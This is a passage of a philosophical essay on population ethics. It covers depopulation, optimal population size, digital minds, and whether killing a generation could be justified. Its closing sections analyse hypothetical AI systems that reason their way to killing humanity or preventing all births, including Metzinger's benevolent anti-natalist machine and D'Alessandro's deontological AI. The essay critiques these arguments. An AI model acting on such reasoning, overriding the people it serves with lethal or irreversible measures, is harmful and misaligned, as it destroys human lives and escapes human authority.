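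The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that depopulation is the more likely long-run problem. Birth rates have fallen in rich and poor countries and under very different governments, and nothing makes them stop falling at two children per couple. Spears and Geruso report that no country where lifetime births fell below 1.9 per woman has since returned to replacement. If the world settled at 1.6, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the one before, and a peak population of 10.3 billion would fall to about 1.2 billion in eight generations.

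They regard this as a loss because fewer people would have good lives and fewer would make discoveries that benefit everyone else. They also argue that population decline would come too late to do much about climate change, since the population will hardly fall in the decades when emissions need to fall. They don't propose forcing anyone to have children.

Long-range population forecasts depend heavily on the assumed birth rate. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by Samir KC, a demographer at the institute. In his central scenario, women eventually have 1.75 children on average and the population falls to about 4.2 billion. Across his four scenarios, the projected population ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

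A critic can also doubt that low birth rates will last. Some religious communities have large families, and if their children do the same, these communities will make up a growing share of the population. A community of one million that tripled in each generation would pass 10 billion in nine generations. But its children would have to stay in the community and have large families themselves for two centuries or more, and birth rates have often fallen in societies where large families were common. Very low fertility has been recorded for only a few generations, which is too short a time to show whether it will last.

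If the population does shrink while the remaining people live better, even the average view gives no reason to end civilisation early, because each new generation raises the average quality of life. If people stop producing new ideas as their numbers fall, living standards might stagnate instead, but not because of the population growth that worried Malthus.

### How many people would be best

In Greaves's account of the best population size at a given time, average welfare first rises with numbers and later falls. It rises because everyone in a very small population is too busy getting food to specialise in medicine or printing, and it falls because crowding, pollution and shortages make life worse in a very large one. On the average view, the best size is where average welfare peaks. On the total view, the best size is larger, because extra good lives can make up for a small loss to everyone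 else, but it is still finite.

If resources are fixed and people produce nothing, the average view implies that the best population is one person, who gets everything. For the total view, suppose that there are 100 billion units of resources and that a share of c units gives a person a welfare of:

w = 100 − 100/c

A share of 1 unit then gives a neutral life.

| Share per person | People (billions) | Welfare per person | Total welfare (billions) |
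|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 75 | 1,875 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 1.25 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Total welfare is highest when each person has 2 units of resources and a welfare of 50. The total view still implies the Repugnant Conclusion if populations can be any size. But when resources are limited, the population with the highest total isn't one of lives barely worth living, because each such life uses resources that would do more good elsewhere. Greaves reports that, for a family of welfare functions common in economics, the best share per person is 1.5 to 2.25 times the share that gives a neutral life. Anyone who thinks people should have many times the neutral share will still find this population too large.

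Most resources, however, are things that people make. An extra person consumes some of what others could have had, but also adds to production. If she produces as much as she consumes, nobody else loses, and on the total view her existence makes things better as long as her life is good. The population is at its best size when adding one more person would lower others' welfare by exactly as much as the welfare in her own life.

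Some products can benefit everyone at once. Ord points out that only one person at a time can use a hammer, but billions can hear a recorded song, so the song does more good in a larger population. The same is true of scientific discoveries, software and medical treatments. A larger population also has more people to create such things. Ord admits that doubling the population may not double the value they produce, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. But people in this kind of work could then halve their hours and still produce as much as before.

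Shortage can lead to invention. Greaves describes the economist Ester Boserup's account of European farming, in which people adopted more productive methods because the population had outgrown the old ones. If the population had stayed small enough for the old methods to support, people might never have changed them. On this account, environmental damage doesn't prove that a population is too large, although a population that ignores the damage may still collapse. Greaves concludes that it is unclear whether the world's population is heading above or below its best size, largely because nobody knows how far technology will improve.

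Even if there are too many people, Dasgupta's two models do not justify ending a civilisation early. In the more realistic model, where doubling both people and capital less than doubles output, the best path leads to a constant population. If the population is above that level, the remedy is fewer births until it falls to that level.

### Why growth must stop, and how it could resume

Physical limits rule out steady exponential growth over long enough periods. At 2% a year, the mass of human bodies would exceed the mass of the Earth in about 1,500 years. Settling space would not solve the problem, because even if people spread outwards at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000. A population growing at 2% a year would multiply by about 400 million over the same period. Technology can raise the output from each unit of matter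 or energy, but presumably not without limit.

So growth must end, but it could end with people living in comfort or at subsistence. Falling birth rates suggest comfort. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since "If Uploads Come First" (1994) that this could change if people learn to run human minds on computers. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he imagines emulations, or ems, which are simulations of particular people's brains detailed enough to think and work as those people would.

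If an em earns more than its hardware costs to run, its owner, or the em itself, can profit by making a copy that does the same work equally well. The copies compete for jobs, so wages fall, and copying continues until an em earns only enough to pay for its hardware. This is Malthus's mechanism without the delay of childhood. Hanson guesses that the em economy might double about every month. At that rate, a million ems could become a trillion in 20 months, if factories could build the hardware fast enough. Most ems would not need to want copies, because a few willing ones would soon outnumber the rest, whereas a few large human families would take centuries to have that effect.

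In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss both minds of this kind and artificial minds not modelled on anyone. They too warn that rapid copying could bring back Malthusian conditions. For example, if a basic income gave every mind an equal share of a fixed fund, each doubling of the population would halve the payment, and a group could increase its part of the fund by copying itself. A society that wanted to prevent this would need rules on copying.

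Shulman and Bostrom also question the link between resources and welfare. Digital minds might need far fewer resources than humans, think faster and feel more intense pleasure. If so, a mind with a thousandth of a person's resources could have a better life than any person. The closed world's assumption that smaller shares mean worse lives may therefore not hold for minds that engineers can redesign, even if it holds for people.

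### Whether life at subsistence would be bad

Hanson does not think that poor ems would be miserable. He points out that most of our ancestors lived near subsistence, and most seem to have found life worth living. Ems would not have to feel hunger or fall ill, and pleasant virtual surroundings would cost little. Employers would also prefer to copy people who liked their work.

The comparison with our ancestors supports this only weakly. Evolution gave them a strong wish to survive, which is not quite the same as a good life, and they had families and festivals that a copy made for a single task might lack. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom worries that competition would favour the most efficient minds, so if play, friendship or even consciousness slowed a mind down, minds without them would take over. The result could be a rich economy in which hardly anybody has a life worth living,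 or in which nobody is conscious at all. Nobody can yet test whether the most productive minds would also be happy.

On the total view, more ems would make the world better only if their lives were worth living. On a critical-level view with the level set at 10, adding ems with a welfare of 5 would make the world worse. That would be a reason to limit copying, even if Hanson is right that such lives are worth living.

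### Measurements, projections and conjectures

The rise in food output and the fall in birth rates since the 1960s are well documented. The peak of 10.3 billion is a projection, but a fairly well-grounded one, because many of the people who will have children in the next few decades are already alive. Projections for 2300 depend almost entirely on the birth rate a demographer assumes. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so Hanson's ems are conjecture, as is any claim about how good or bad their lives would be.

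The measured trend therefore counts against ending humanity now because of overpopulation. The best argument that population could again outgrow resources concerns digital minds, where the evidence is weakest. Even in that case, limiting how many copies are made would deal with the danger without ending the civilisation.

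## From a better outcome to killing people

Suppose a civilisation is about to produce a generation with bad lives. Other things being equal, it would be better if that generation never existed. Whether anyone may kill to prevent this depends on what else could prevent it and on whether a better outcome can justify killing at all.

### Three options in generation 4

In the closed world, generation 4 is alive and generation 5 has not been born. Growth can continue, the members of generation 4 can have no children, or somebody can kill all 80 billion of them halfway through their lives. Suppose dying then halves a person's lifetime welfare from 5 to 2.5. The table gives totals and values in billions.

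| What happens | People who ever live (billions) | Total view | Critical level of 10 | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth runs on | 310 | 2,840 | −260 | 9.2 |
| Nobody in generation 4 has children | 150 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 20 |
| Somebody kills generation 4 | 150 | 2,800 | 1,300 | 18.7 |

Killing is never the best option here. The same 150 billion people live whether generation 4 has no children or dies early, and an early death makes 80 billion of them worse off and nobody better off.

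Compared with letting growth continue, though, killing scores much better on the average view and at a critical level of 10. It scores slightly worse on the total view, because generation 4 would lose 200 billion points, while the lives of generation 5 would subtract only 160 billion. Killing scores better on the total view too if generation 5 would average below −1.25. At an average of −2, for example, the total is 2,680 billion with growth and 2,800 billion with killing.

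An argument for killing therefore depends on the premise that nobody can prevent the births. This is hard to believe, since anyone able to kill 80 billion people could presumably supply them with contraceptives instead.

The figures leave out several harms. If people learned of a plan to kill them, they would live in fear, and if the killing took years, the survivors would grieve. Preventing births does harm too, including the disappointment of people who wanted children, the brutality of enforcement and an old age with no younger people to help. On the total view, preventing births beats growth by 2 points for each member of generation 4, so it would be worse than growth if these harms lowered their welfare by more than 2 points each. If the loss were more than 2.5 points each, the rest of their lives would be bad on balance, and killing them would be the best of the three options on the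 average view and at a critical level of 10. Many of them might still want to live, but the table doesn't take their wishes into account.

A similar problem arises if generation 5 is already alive. Dying halfway through life would raise each person's welfare from −1 to −0.5, which would improve the history on all three views. It is too late to prevent these people's births, so the case against killing them has to be based on something other than the ranking.

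### The benevolent world-exploder

Negative utilitarians would rank the three options differently. If each member of generation 4 has 30 units of suffering spread evenly over life, a painless death at the halfway point spares each person 15 units. Killing everyone at that point therefore leaves 1,200 billion fewer units of suffering than preventing births does.

R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) made this kind of result the best-known objection to the view. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People left alive would certainly suffer some pain before they died naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian must call it the ruler's duty. Smart thought we would surely call it wicked. He argued that the view also implied that painless murder would benefit its victim, that mourning would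 be irrational and that the state could license the killing of unwanted children. Even a painful murder could benefit its victim, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people outweigh the pain of a brief stabbing.

Karl Popper, whose remarks prompted the objection, also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and oppose tyranny. A ruler who blows up the world seems to violate both principles. Smart answered that these principles are justified by their consequences. Tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but after the explosion there is "no long run to worry about". The same answer applies to any rule against killing that is justified only by the later effects of breaking it. Such a rule gives no reason against a killing that leaves nobody to feel those effects.

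His brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that a charitable reader wouldn't take Popper to be a negative utilitarian. Others have changed the theory to escape the objection. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) adds a need for autonomy alongside the need to avoid suffering, and a clause for cases where the two conflict, so that the theory doesn't require ending all sentient life. The clause works as a constraint, so this version no longer simply minimises what is bad.

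### The replacement argument

Smart thought that traditional utilitarianism does better, because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarianism is open to much the same charge. He defines it as the theory that an act is right if and only if no other available act would lead to a greater sum of well-being. He compares several cases.

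In Elimination, someone can painlessly kill all humans or all sentient beings on Earth, and negative utilitarianism implies that this would be right. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill them and replace them with new beings, perhaps brains in vats or sentient machines, whose total well-being may be only slightly greater. Suboptimal Paradise is similar, except that the people killed live in a world without suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in the last two cases.

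The last two cases are versions of the replacement argument. Dale Jamieson described it in 1984 as a reason many philosophers had for rejecting total utilitarianism. Knutsson complains that the academic literature has hardly mentioned it since, although philosophers still cite Smart's objection. Ingemar Hedenius had published a Swedish version of Smart's argument before Smart did, in 1955, aimed at a theory he held himself.

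The argument damages the total view most. Suppose a woman in generation 1 is halfway through a life worth 80 points, with 40 still to come, and her death would free the resources for one newcomer. On the total view, killing her improves the history if the newcomer's lifetime welfare would be above 40. With a critical level of 10, it must be above 50, because the history now includes an extra person. On the average view, if all ten billion members of generation 1 are killed and replaced this way and nobody else ever lives, the newcomers need more than 120 each to raise the average. But on any of these views, killing and replacing people improves the history if the newcomers would be happy enough.

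A total utilitarian can also have a reason to kill everyone without replacing them. J. J. C. Smart wrote that only a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who thought that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy, could be both a classical utilitarian and a benevolent world-exploder. Knutsson points out that this is too reassuring, because the people alive now need not be miserable. The 80 billion members of generation 4 all have lives worth living. If generation 5 would have an average welfare below −1.25 and nobody could prevent its birth in any other way, traditional utilitarianism would still imply that killing generation 4 was better than leaving them alone.

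*Against Animal Replaceability*, a paper about killing animals, argues that utilitarians can object to killing and replacement because the value of a new life can make up for a killing only if the new life is a consequence of that killing. A farmer who slaughters a cow and then breeds another has performed two actions, and the second cow results from both, not from the slaughter alone. This objection fails if a single action does both things, as when someone starts a machine that kills and replaces people automatically. It also doesn't protect generation 4, since killing them prevents the births of generation 5 without any further action. And a utilitarian who has to choose between whole plans will still prefer the plan that includes the killing if its total value is greater.

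Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, agrees that objections that apply to both theories do little to show which is better, and looks for new ones that apply only to negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that classical utilitarianism faces counterparts to these new objections, and that the counterparts are worse. Whichever side is right, both theories imply that killing everyone would be right in some possible case. Utilitarians have three standard defences against smaller examples of this kind, such as the doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save five. Knutsson asks whether any of these defences works better for traditional utilitarianism than for negative utilitarianism.

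### Accepting the result

A utilitarian can say that the killing would be right and that our revulsion is a poor guide. Richard Ngo (2019) asked about Knutsson's cases in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments*. One commenter answered that evolution gave us many of our moral intuitions because they were useful to our ancestors, whether or not they were true. Torbjörn Tännsjö similarly thinks that the doctor should kill the patient if there would be no bad side effects, and that our reluctance comes from an evolved aversion to using physical force at close quarters.

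In an appendix to the online version of his paper, Knutsson (2017) objects that Tännsjö's argument gives no reason to trust our intuitions about one kind of utilitarianism more than those about the other. The argument also seems a poor explanation of Smart's example, because using the weapon still seems wicked even though the ruler never touches anyone.

Traditional utilitarians might say that their theory at least recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson answers that nobody has explained how to count situations. He adds that traditional utilitarianism sometimes recommends killing everyone when negative utilitarianism forbids it, for instance when our replacements would suffer more than we do but also have much more happiness.

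Knutsson finds the traditional theory's implications more objectionable, because killing to prevent something bad is one of the easier kinds of killing to defend. We put down injured animals, and a police officer may shoot someone who is about to kill a member of the public. Making room for happier beings seems a much worse reason to kill. This contrast is persuasive, but his examples support Elimination less well. We kill the animal for its own sake and the officer shoots an attacker, whereas most members of generation 4 are neither in agony nor attacking anyone. Knutsson can reply that death would spare each of them some suffering and, since he denies that positive well-being exists, would deprive them of nothing good, though they would presumably disagree.

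Knutsson also argues that the present world would be no great loss, because most sentient beings fare badly. He cites two specialists who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, but chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. He thinks the higher figures are too optimistic, and he may be right. But the specialists disagree by 11 points about such a common animal, so an estimate of the world's total welfare is a weak basis for destroying the world.

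### Whether it would ever be the best act

Another defence is that killing everyone would never have the best results in practice. People with different values usually gain more by compromising than by fighting, and someone known to be planning a massacre would find few partners. Knutsson accepts that these tactical reasons are strong, but points out that negative utilitarians have them too. Negative utilitarians also have some reasons of their own. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in the space they left. If all sentient life on Earth died, it might evolve again. If humanity survived, it might one day reduce suffering elsewhere, though it might also spread it.

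Knutsson concludes that negative and traditional utilitarianism seem about equally likely to recommend killing everyone at some point, and that anyone who disagrees needs to say why. Negative utilitarianism may seem more dangerous because killing everyone seems easier than also replacing them with happier beings. But Knutsson regards artificial intelligence as one of the more feasible causes of human extinction, and it might also create vast numbers of new sentient beings.

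In the forum discussion, a commenter called Carl gave a fuller version of the practical defence. He doesn't consider himself a utilitarian, but argued that utilitarians should commit in advance not to harm everyone else, because they would gain more from cooperation. Since the universe contains billions of galaxies, he thought it would be absurdly overconfident to refuse to leave even one for the people who already exist.

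Knutsson answered with the case of a dictator who has made no such commitment and is powerful enough to ignore everyone else's wishes. Carl replied that the dictator might be living in a computer simulation, or that his choice might be evidence of what dictators on other planets would do. Carl admitted that if we stipulate that neither is true, the dictator would commit atrocities, and that everyone else therefore has a reason to keep such people from power. This doesn't give the dictator himself a reason to refrain. Knutsson objected that reasoning about simulations and distant planets is speculative and may be mistaken, in which case the killing could be optimal.

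Ordinary uncertainty provides a better practical argument against killing. Suppose the dictator rules generation 4, can't prevent births and thinks that generation 5 will average either −2 or 2. On the total view, killing generation 4 gains 120 billion points if the average would be −2 and loses 520 billion if it would be 2. He would have to be more than 81% sure of the bad outcome before killing had the higher expected total. The two outcomes are only four points apart, on a scale where nobody knows exactly where zero lies. But if he were 90% sure of the bad outcome, the same calculation would favour killing.

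### Whether good people would do the calculation

On the remaining defence, the right act is the one with the best results, but people tend to do best when they don't decide what to do by comparing results, so they should follow ordinary moral rules and develop a character that makes mass murder unthinkable. Philosophers call this view indirect act-utilitarianism, and R. M. Hare is one of its best-known supporters.

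Knutsson replies that the theory still makes killing everyone right whenever it would have the best results, so even someone of excellent character would then be wrong to refuse. The best character also varies from person to person. If killing everyone could sometimes be right, it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to do it. And if people should ever calculate the results of their actions, a choice that affects everyone seems an obvious time to do so. A negative utilitarian can use the same defence, so it gives neither theory an advantage.

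As practical advice, the defence is stronger than this suggests. An official who calculates that mass killing would be best is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception, and a rule against acting on such calculations would save many lives. But the rule doesn't explain what is wrong with killing people when the calculation is correct, and the victims would still have a complaint in that case.

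### Rights, consent and people who never exist

In *War and Massacre* (1972), Thomas Nagel traces such dilemmas to two kinds of moral reason. Utilitarian reasons are mainly about what will happen, and what he calls absolutist reasons are mainly about what we are doing. Both matter because we choose between courses of action as well as between outcomes. Handing out contraceptives and killing generation 4 would both end the closed world, but only the killer would do something terrible to the people who live there.

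One explanation is that people who exist have rights, while nobody's rights are violated if generation 5 never exists. The members of generation 4 have plans and attachments, and they haven't agreed to die. Someone who accepts this explanation can still use the total view to rank outcomes. They need only deny that a point of welfare lost in a killing is morally interchangeable with a point missing because somebody never existed.

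Whether a better outcome can justify killing depends partly on which right the killing violates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes an influential theory based on the right not to be used merely as a means to good consequences without one's consent. This theory explains why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with her organs, while a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. The surgeon needs the patient's body to save the five, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five workers even if nobody were on the other track.

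By this test, killing generation 4 doesn't use anyone. The killer wants generation 5 not to exist, and it also wouldn't exist if generation 4 had never lived. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, supporters of the theory must turn to rules derived from consequences to explain why it is wrong to kill people without using them. Those rules don't help when the killing supposedly has good consequences. An adequate constraint must therefore forbid killing people, whether or not the killer has a use for them. Some of the other theories in the same article include such a constraint, for example a duty never to kill in carrying out an intention to kill.

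Critics find this kind of duty self-absorbed because it lets people avoid doing wrong themselves while the world gets much worse. The criticism has some force if killing is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but very little when a civilisation can have fewer children instead.

A defender of killing might also appeal to rights. If creating a miserable child wrongs that child, then the parents in generation 4 are about to wrong 160 billion people, and we normally allow force to defend victims. But defensive force must be necessary and proportionate. Contraception would make killing unnecessary, and few people think we may kill someone to spare two others a life one point below neutral.

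Consent can change how wrong an act is without changing its effect on total welfare. In the forum discussion, another commenter imagined that almost all humans had become utilitarians and someone then invented a way to replace them with happier beings. One reply said the case would be much less repugnant if they chose to be replaced, because they wouldn't necessarily be harming anyone else. But young children can't give this kind of consent, and nobody can give it for another adult. Even if only one person in a thousand in generation 4 refused, killing everyone would mean murdering 80 million people who wanted to live.

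### When the stakes are vast

Some people who accept a constraint on killing think it gives way when enough is at stake. Rawling writes in *Deontology* that stricter theorists forbid intentionally killing an innocent person even when this is the only way to prevent many other such killings. Others accept only threshold constraints, which forbid certain kinds of act up to a certain point.

Suppose killing is permissible only if it prevents at least a thousand times as much harm as it does. Killing generation 4 does its members 200 billion points of harm, so it would have to prevent 200,000 billion. If all of that harm fell on the 160 billion people of generation 5, their lives would have to average −1,250, which is absurdly low on a scale where the best lives are at 80. But a growing population can meet the threshold without anyone's life being nearly so bad. If every life from generation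 5 onwards were at −1.25 and the population kept doubling, ten generations would be enough.

This result depends on adding up slight harms to very many people, which is open to question. A comment on Richard Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* attributes to Andreas Mogensen the objection that small harms may add up without limit when we ask how bad an outcome is, but not when we ask how strong a reason we have to act. A vast number of lives at −1.25 could then be a terrible outcome without justifying killing one person to prevent it. The objection is weaker if future people would have lives of torture, because each of them would have a very strong complaint on their own.

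Chappell finds it puzzling to hold that you ought to do something while hoping that you will fail to do it. Someone who refuses to kill generation 4, but thinks it would be better overall if the killing took place, seems to be in this position. A believer in constraints can answer that a history containing a mass murder isn't preferable overall, even if it contains more welfare. On this answer, what we should prefer can differ from the rankings in the table, which depend on welfare alone.

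Philosophers who stress the importance of the far future disagree with their critics about how much high stakes can justify. Mogensen's *Staking our future* examines a principle he finds in the work of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, that constraints tend to be insignificant by comparison when the stakes are high. The version Chappell quotes from them requires us to choose a near-best option only when no serious constraint stands in the way. Without that condition, the principle would seem to permit atrocities. Chappell points out that someone who thinks killing is always wrong can accept the version he quotes. It may require great sacrifices for the future, but it does not permit killing anyone.

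### Whether limits on births need their own justification

Preventing births is much better than killing, but it still needs a defence when it is compulsory. If the members of generation 4 freely decide not to have children, they violate nobody's rights. A compulsory limit, however, is imposed on people who already exist, and forced sterilisation invades their bodies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a libertarian view on which nobody may coerce people even into giving help they have a duty to give. That would rule out compulsory limits, but also much ordinary taxation, so most people will want a less sweeping principle. The usual reason for restricting someone's freedom is to prevent serious harm to others. This reason only weakly supports a limit that prevents generation 5, because its members would be just one point below neutral. It doesn't support a limit that prevents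 generation 4, whose 80 billion people would have lives worth living and would take nothing from anyone before them. The only reason to prevent their births would be that a history with them has a lower average or falls short of a critical level, and it seems wrong to sterilise people by force on the basis of such a disputed theory.

Another possible justification is that people would accept the limit. Contractualists, who judge acts by the principles that people could agree to or could not reasonably reject, might defend a rule that helps everyone achieve what they want. Each couple in generation 4 might want four children whatever others do, but prefer a world in which every couple has one. With one child per couple, generation 5 would have 40 billion members. If they lived at level 20, as generation 3 did, the history would total 3,800 billion, 800 billion more than if nobody had children.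 The limit that is easiest to justify therefore lets the civilisation continue.

Even then, the authorities would need to show that milder measures had failed. Schooling and contraception have helped to lower birth rates in much of the world, so compulsion has rarely been the only option. A ranking of outcomes can badly understate how much this requirement matters. At a critical level of 10, preventing generation 5 scores 1,760 billion points higher than letting growth continue, or 22 points for each member of generation 4. A campaign of forced sterilisation that lowered their lifetime welfare from 5 to −16 would therefore still rank above doing nothing.

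## Whether an AI in charge of population could soundly choose lethal measures

Suppose that the members of generation 4 hand population policy to an artificial intelligence, because it forecasts better than they can and they trust it to be impartial. The AI expects generation 5 to have bad lives, and it decides to kill everyone now alive before they can have children. Its reasoning might run as follows:

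1. If growth continues, the people of the next generation will have lives below a certain level of welfare.
2. Adding people below that level makes the history worse, and by more than killing the present generation would.
3. No milder measure can prevent those births.
4. When no milder measure can prevent a worse history, it is permissible to kill people to prevent it.
5. The AI is entitled to make this decision and carry it out.

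It follows that the AI may kill the present generation.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. This argument is valid, but it needs all five premises. A shorter version that goes straight from "the history would be better without these births" to "the AI may kill the parents" is invalid because it leaves out contraception, the ethics of killing and the question of who may decide. The longer version also becomes invalid if its first two premises involve different levels. For example, an AI might forecast that people will be dissatisfied in most years of their lives, then apply a cutoff meant for whole lives. Each premise could be true in its own sense without the conclusion following.

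Greater intelligence helps with some of these premises much more than with others. Better data might well improve the forecast. But a more capable AI would be better at finding ways to lower birth rates, so a milder measure is more likely to be available. Skill at forecasting is no evidence that killing is permissible. The AI's authority depends on what people have agreed to let it do, not on whether its reasoning is correct.

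The table shows where different views reject the argument if generation 5 would live at −1.

| View | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Total view | That the births would be worse than the killing, since they subtract 160 billion points and the killing subtracts 200 billion |
| Average view, or a critical level of 10 | Nothing about which history is better |
| Strict person-affecting view | That the births make the history worse, since they are worse for nobody |
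| Negative utilitarianism | Nothing about value or about killing, and it doesn't need the premise about milder measures |
| Benatar's anti-natalism | That killing is permissible |
| Any view with a strict constraint on killing | That killing is permissible |

The total, average and critical-level views only rank outcomes, so accepting one of them doesn't commit anyone to the premise about killing. Supporters who also think that the right act is always the one with the best outcome cannot reject that premise, and they have no separate test of whether the AI has the authority to kill. If killing were the best act available, they would have to accept that the AI may do it, though they could still say that nobody should have given it the power. Other people can reject the premise about authority whatever they think about value.

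### A benevolent machine that prefers extinction

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligent machine that respects human interests and understands our minds better than we do. Its makers accept it as an authority on both facts and ethics. It finds that conscious creatures on Earth suffer far more than they notice, because evolution built self-deception into their nervous systems, and that their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance of joy and suffering. It also finds that suffering brings an urgent need for change that joy does not. It concludes that it should minimise suffering instead of maximising happiness, and that non-existence would be in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. People can't see this because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, a readiness to do almost anything to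 go on existing.

Metzinger writes that the scenario is "not a prediction" and gives it no probability. He offers it as a tool for thinking, to keep the public debate about AI from becoming shallow and to show that a machine could arrive at anti-natalism through genuine altruism, without any fault in the values its makers gave it. He notes that anti-natalists don't generally call for killing anyone, and he imagines the machine trying to convince people to end their existence peacefully. Even if the machine is right about everything, then, it has established only that future lives will be bad and make the history worse.

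Both of those claims are open to serious doubt. Metzinger accepts that the premise about hidden suffering might be false, and that people might make it false with meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain. The machine might help them, which would be a much milder measure than extinction, though he notes that wild animals would go on suffering. The step from urgency to priority is also doubtful. Someone in pain wants it to stop at once, while someone enjoying a concert may want nothing to change, but it doesn't follow that the pain is worse than the enjoyment is good.

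Gloor's main objection in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* is that the machine's conclusion depends on choices its makers have already made. They must specify what they mean by ethics, and Gloor suspects that there is no uniquely correct way to do so. If the machine infers people's values from their choices, it will never find that they are biased towards existing. If it works from what better-informed and more consistent versions of them would want, it must resolve their inconsistencies, and different methods of doing so give different answers.

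Gloor asks whether we would give such a machine instructions that allow it to conclude that humanity should end, or rule this out in advance. Ruling it out might preserve a moral mistake we haven't noticed, but allowing it might lead to supposed moral progress unrelated to anything people now care about. The choice is easier if the machine can only give advice, because people could then let it argue for any conclusion without giving it the means to act on one they reject.

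### Whether moral rules are a safeguard

An engineer who distrusts maximising total welfare might give the AI moral rules, such as a rule against harming people. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that this is less safe than it seems. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Many accept a harm-benefit asymmetry, which means that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount. This asymmetry explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save another, although it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million.

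D'Alessandro shows how this asymmetry can lead to anti-natalism without assuming that most lives are bad. Having a child causes someone to experience both pain and pleasure. If causing pain harms the child and causing pleasure benefits them, having a child is permissible only if the benefits are far greater than the harms. In a typical life, they may not be. Suppose that the benefits must be at least ten times as great, and that each person in generation 1 has 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The ratio is only nine to one, so it would be wrong to create even the best lives in the closed world.

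In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) derive a stranger result from similar principles. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. Even a tiny delay means a different person is born, who affects others in turn. Over the centuries, the trip will lead to many deaths and probably prevent about as many.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to the supermarket to shaking a sealed box of enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes the box gains a dollar and either saves a life or kills someone, without knowing which is more likely. They think a deontologist must refuse to shake the box, and should therefore refuse to drive to the supermarket. Deaths will also follow if the driver stays at home, but most deontologists think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow one. Suppose that causing a death counts three times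 as much as allowing one, and that saving a life counts as much as allowing someone else to save it. If one death and one rescue follow either choice, driving scores −3 + 1, or −2, and staying at home scores −1 + 1, or 0. The same reasoning applies to almost everything anyone does, which implies that people should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and think the best way for deontologists to avoid it is to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future. Unruh's *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) offers a less demanding reply, which D'Alessandro thinks is correct. On this view, causing harm is worse than allowing it only if, judged beforehand, the act increases somebody's risk of harm. Driving to the supermarket may change who dies centuries from now, but it doesn't noticeably raise the risk for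 any particular person. Killing generation 4 raises each member's risk of death to certainty, so the reply avoids paralysis without weakening the rule against killing.

It is less clear whether Unruh's reply also defeats the argument against having children. A person who would otherwise never exist has no earlier level of risk for birth to raise, but an anti-natalist can answer that birth exposes them to every risk in life. Deontologists can also reply that the good in most lives outweighs the bad by a large enough margin, or that people are the best judges of their own lives and most are glad to have been born.

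### From refusing to help to killing

An AI that thought procreation wrong might refuse to assist with it. Most deontologists think that constraints are agent-relative, meaning that they tell each agent what not to do and don't require anyone to minimise wrongdoing in the world. D'Alessandro describes how such an AI could still be dangerous. It might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds. If it aimed to minimise the number of wrongs it would ever commit, it might kill about 10 billion people now to avoid helping create 10^23 or more later.

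D'Alessandro quotes a principle that someone should violate a few rights to avoid later violating more rights that are "at least as stringent". This principle justifies killing people to avoid creating more people only if creating a person is at least as serious a wrong as killing one. Few anti-natalists believe this, and Benatar explicitly rejects killing as a route to extinction.

D'Alessandro gives another argument that doesn't need the assumption. On W. D. Ross's theory, people have several basic duties and must weigh them against each other in each case. A duty not to create a vastly larger number of people who would suffer might then outweigh even a strong duty not to harm existing people. Like a threshold for killing, this argument works only if lesser wrongs to very many people add up without limit. The AI could instead shut itself down, which would harm nobody and avoid helping to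 create anyone. D'Alessandro replies that its owners might then replace it with a more obedient version, or might have designed it so that it can't shut itself down.

Another danger is that an AI might refuse to add up harms to different people, as some deontologists do. According to D'Alessandro, some of these deontologists think there is no more moral reason to prevent a million deaths than to prevent one. An AI with this view might flip a coin to choose between saving one person and saving everyone else.

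These routes don't show that every rule against killing is unsafe. A rule that forbids the AI to kill anyone now, whatever it or others might do later, would block the first two routes. D'Alessandro warns that absolute prohibitions are hard to add to a wider theory of choice. Nearly every act has some small chance of killing someone, so an AI that had to avoid every such risk could do almost nothing. Any limit on permitted risk would be somewhat arbitrary, and the AI would still need guidance if every option exceeded it. But these difficulties arise mainly for acts with uncertain effects. Killing 80 billion people on purpose would exceed any risk limit a sensible designer might choose.

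### An AI without a fixed objective

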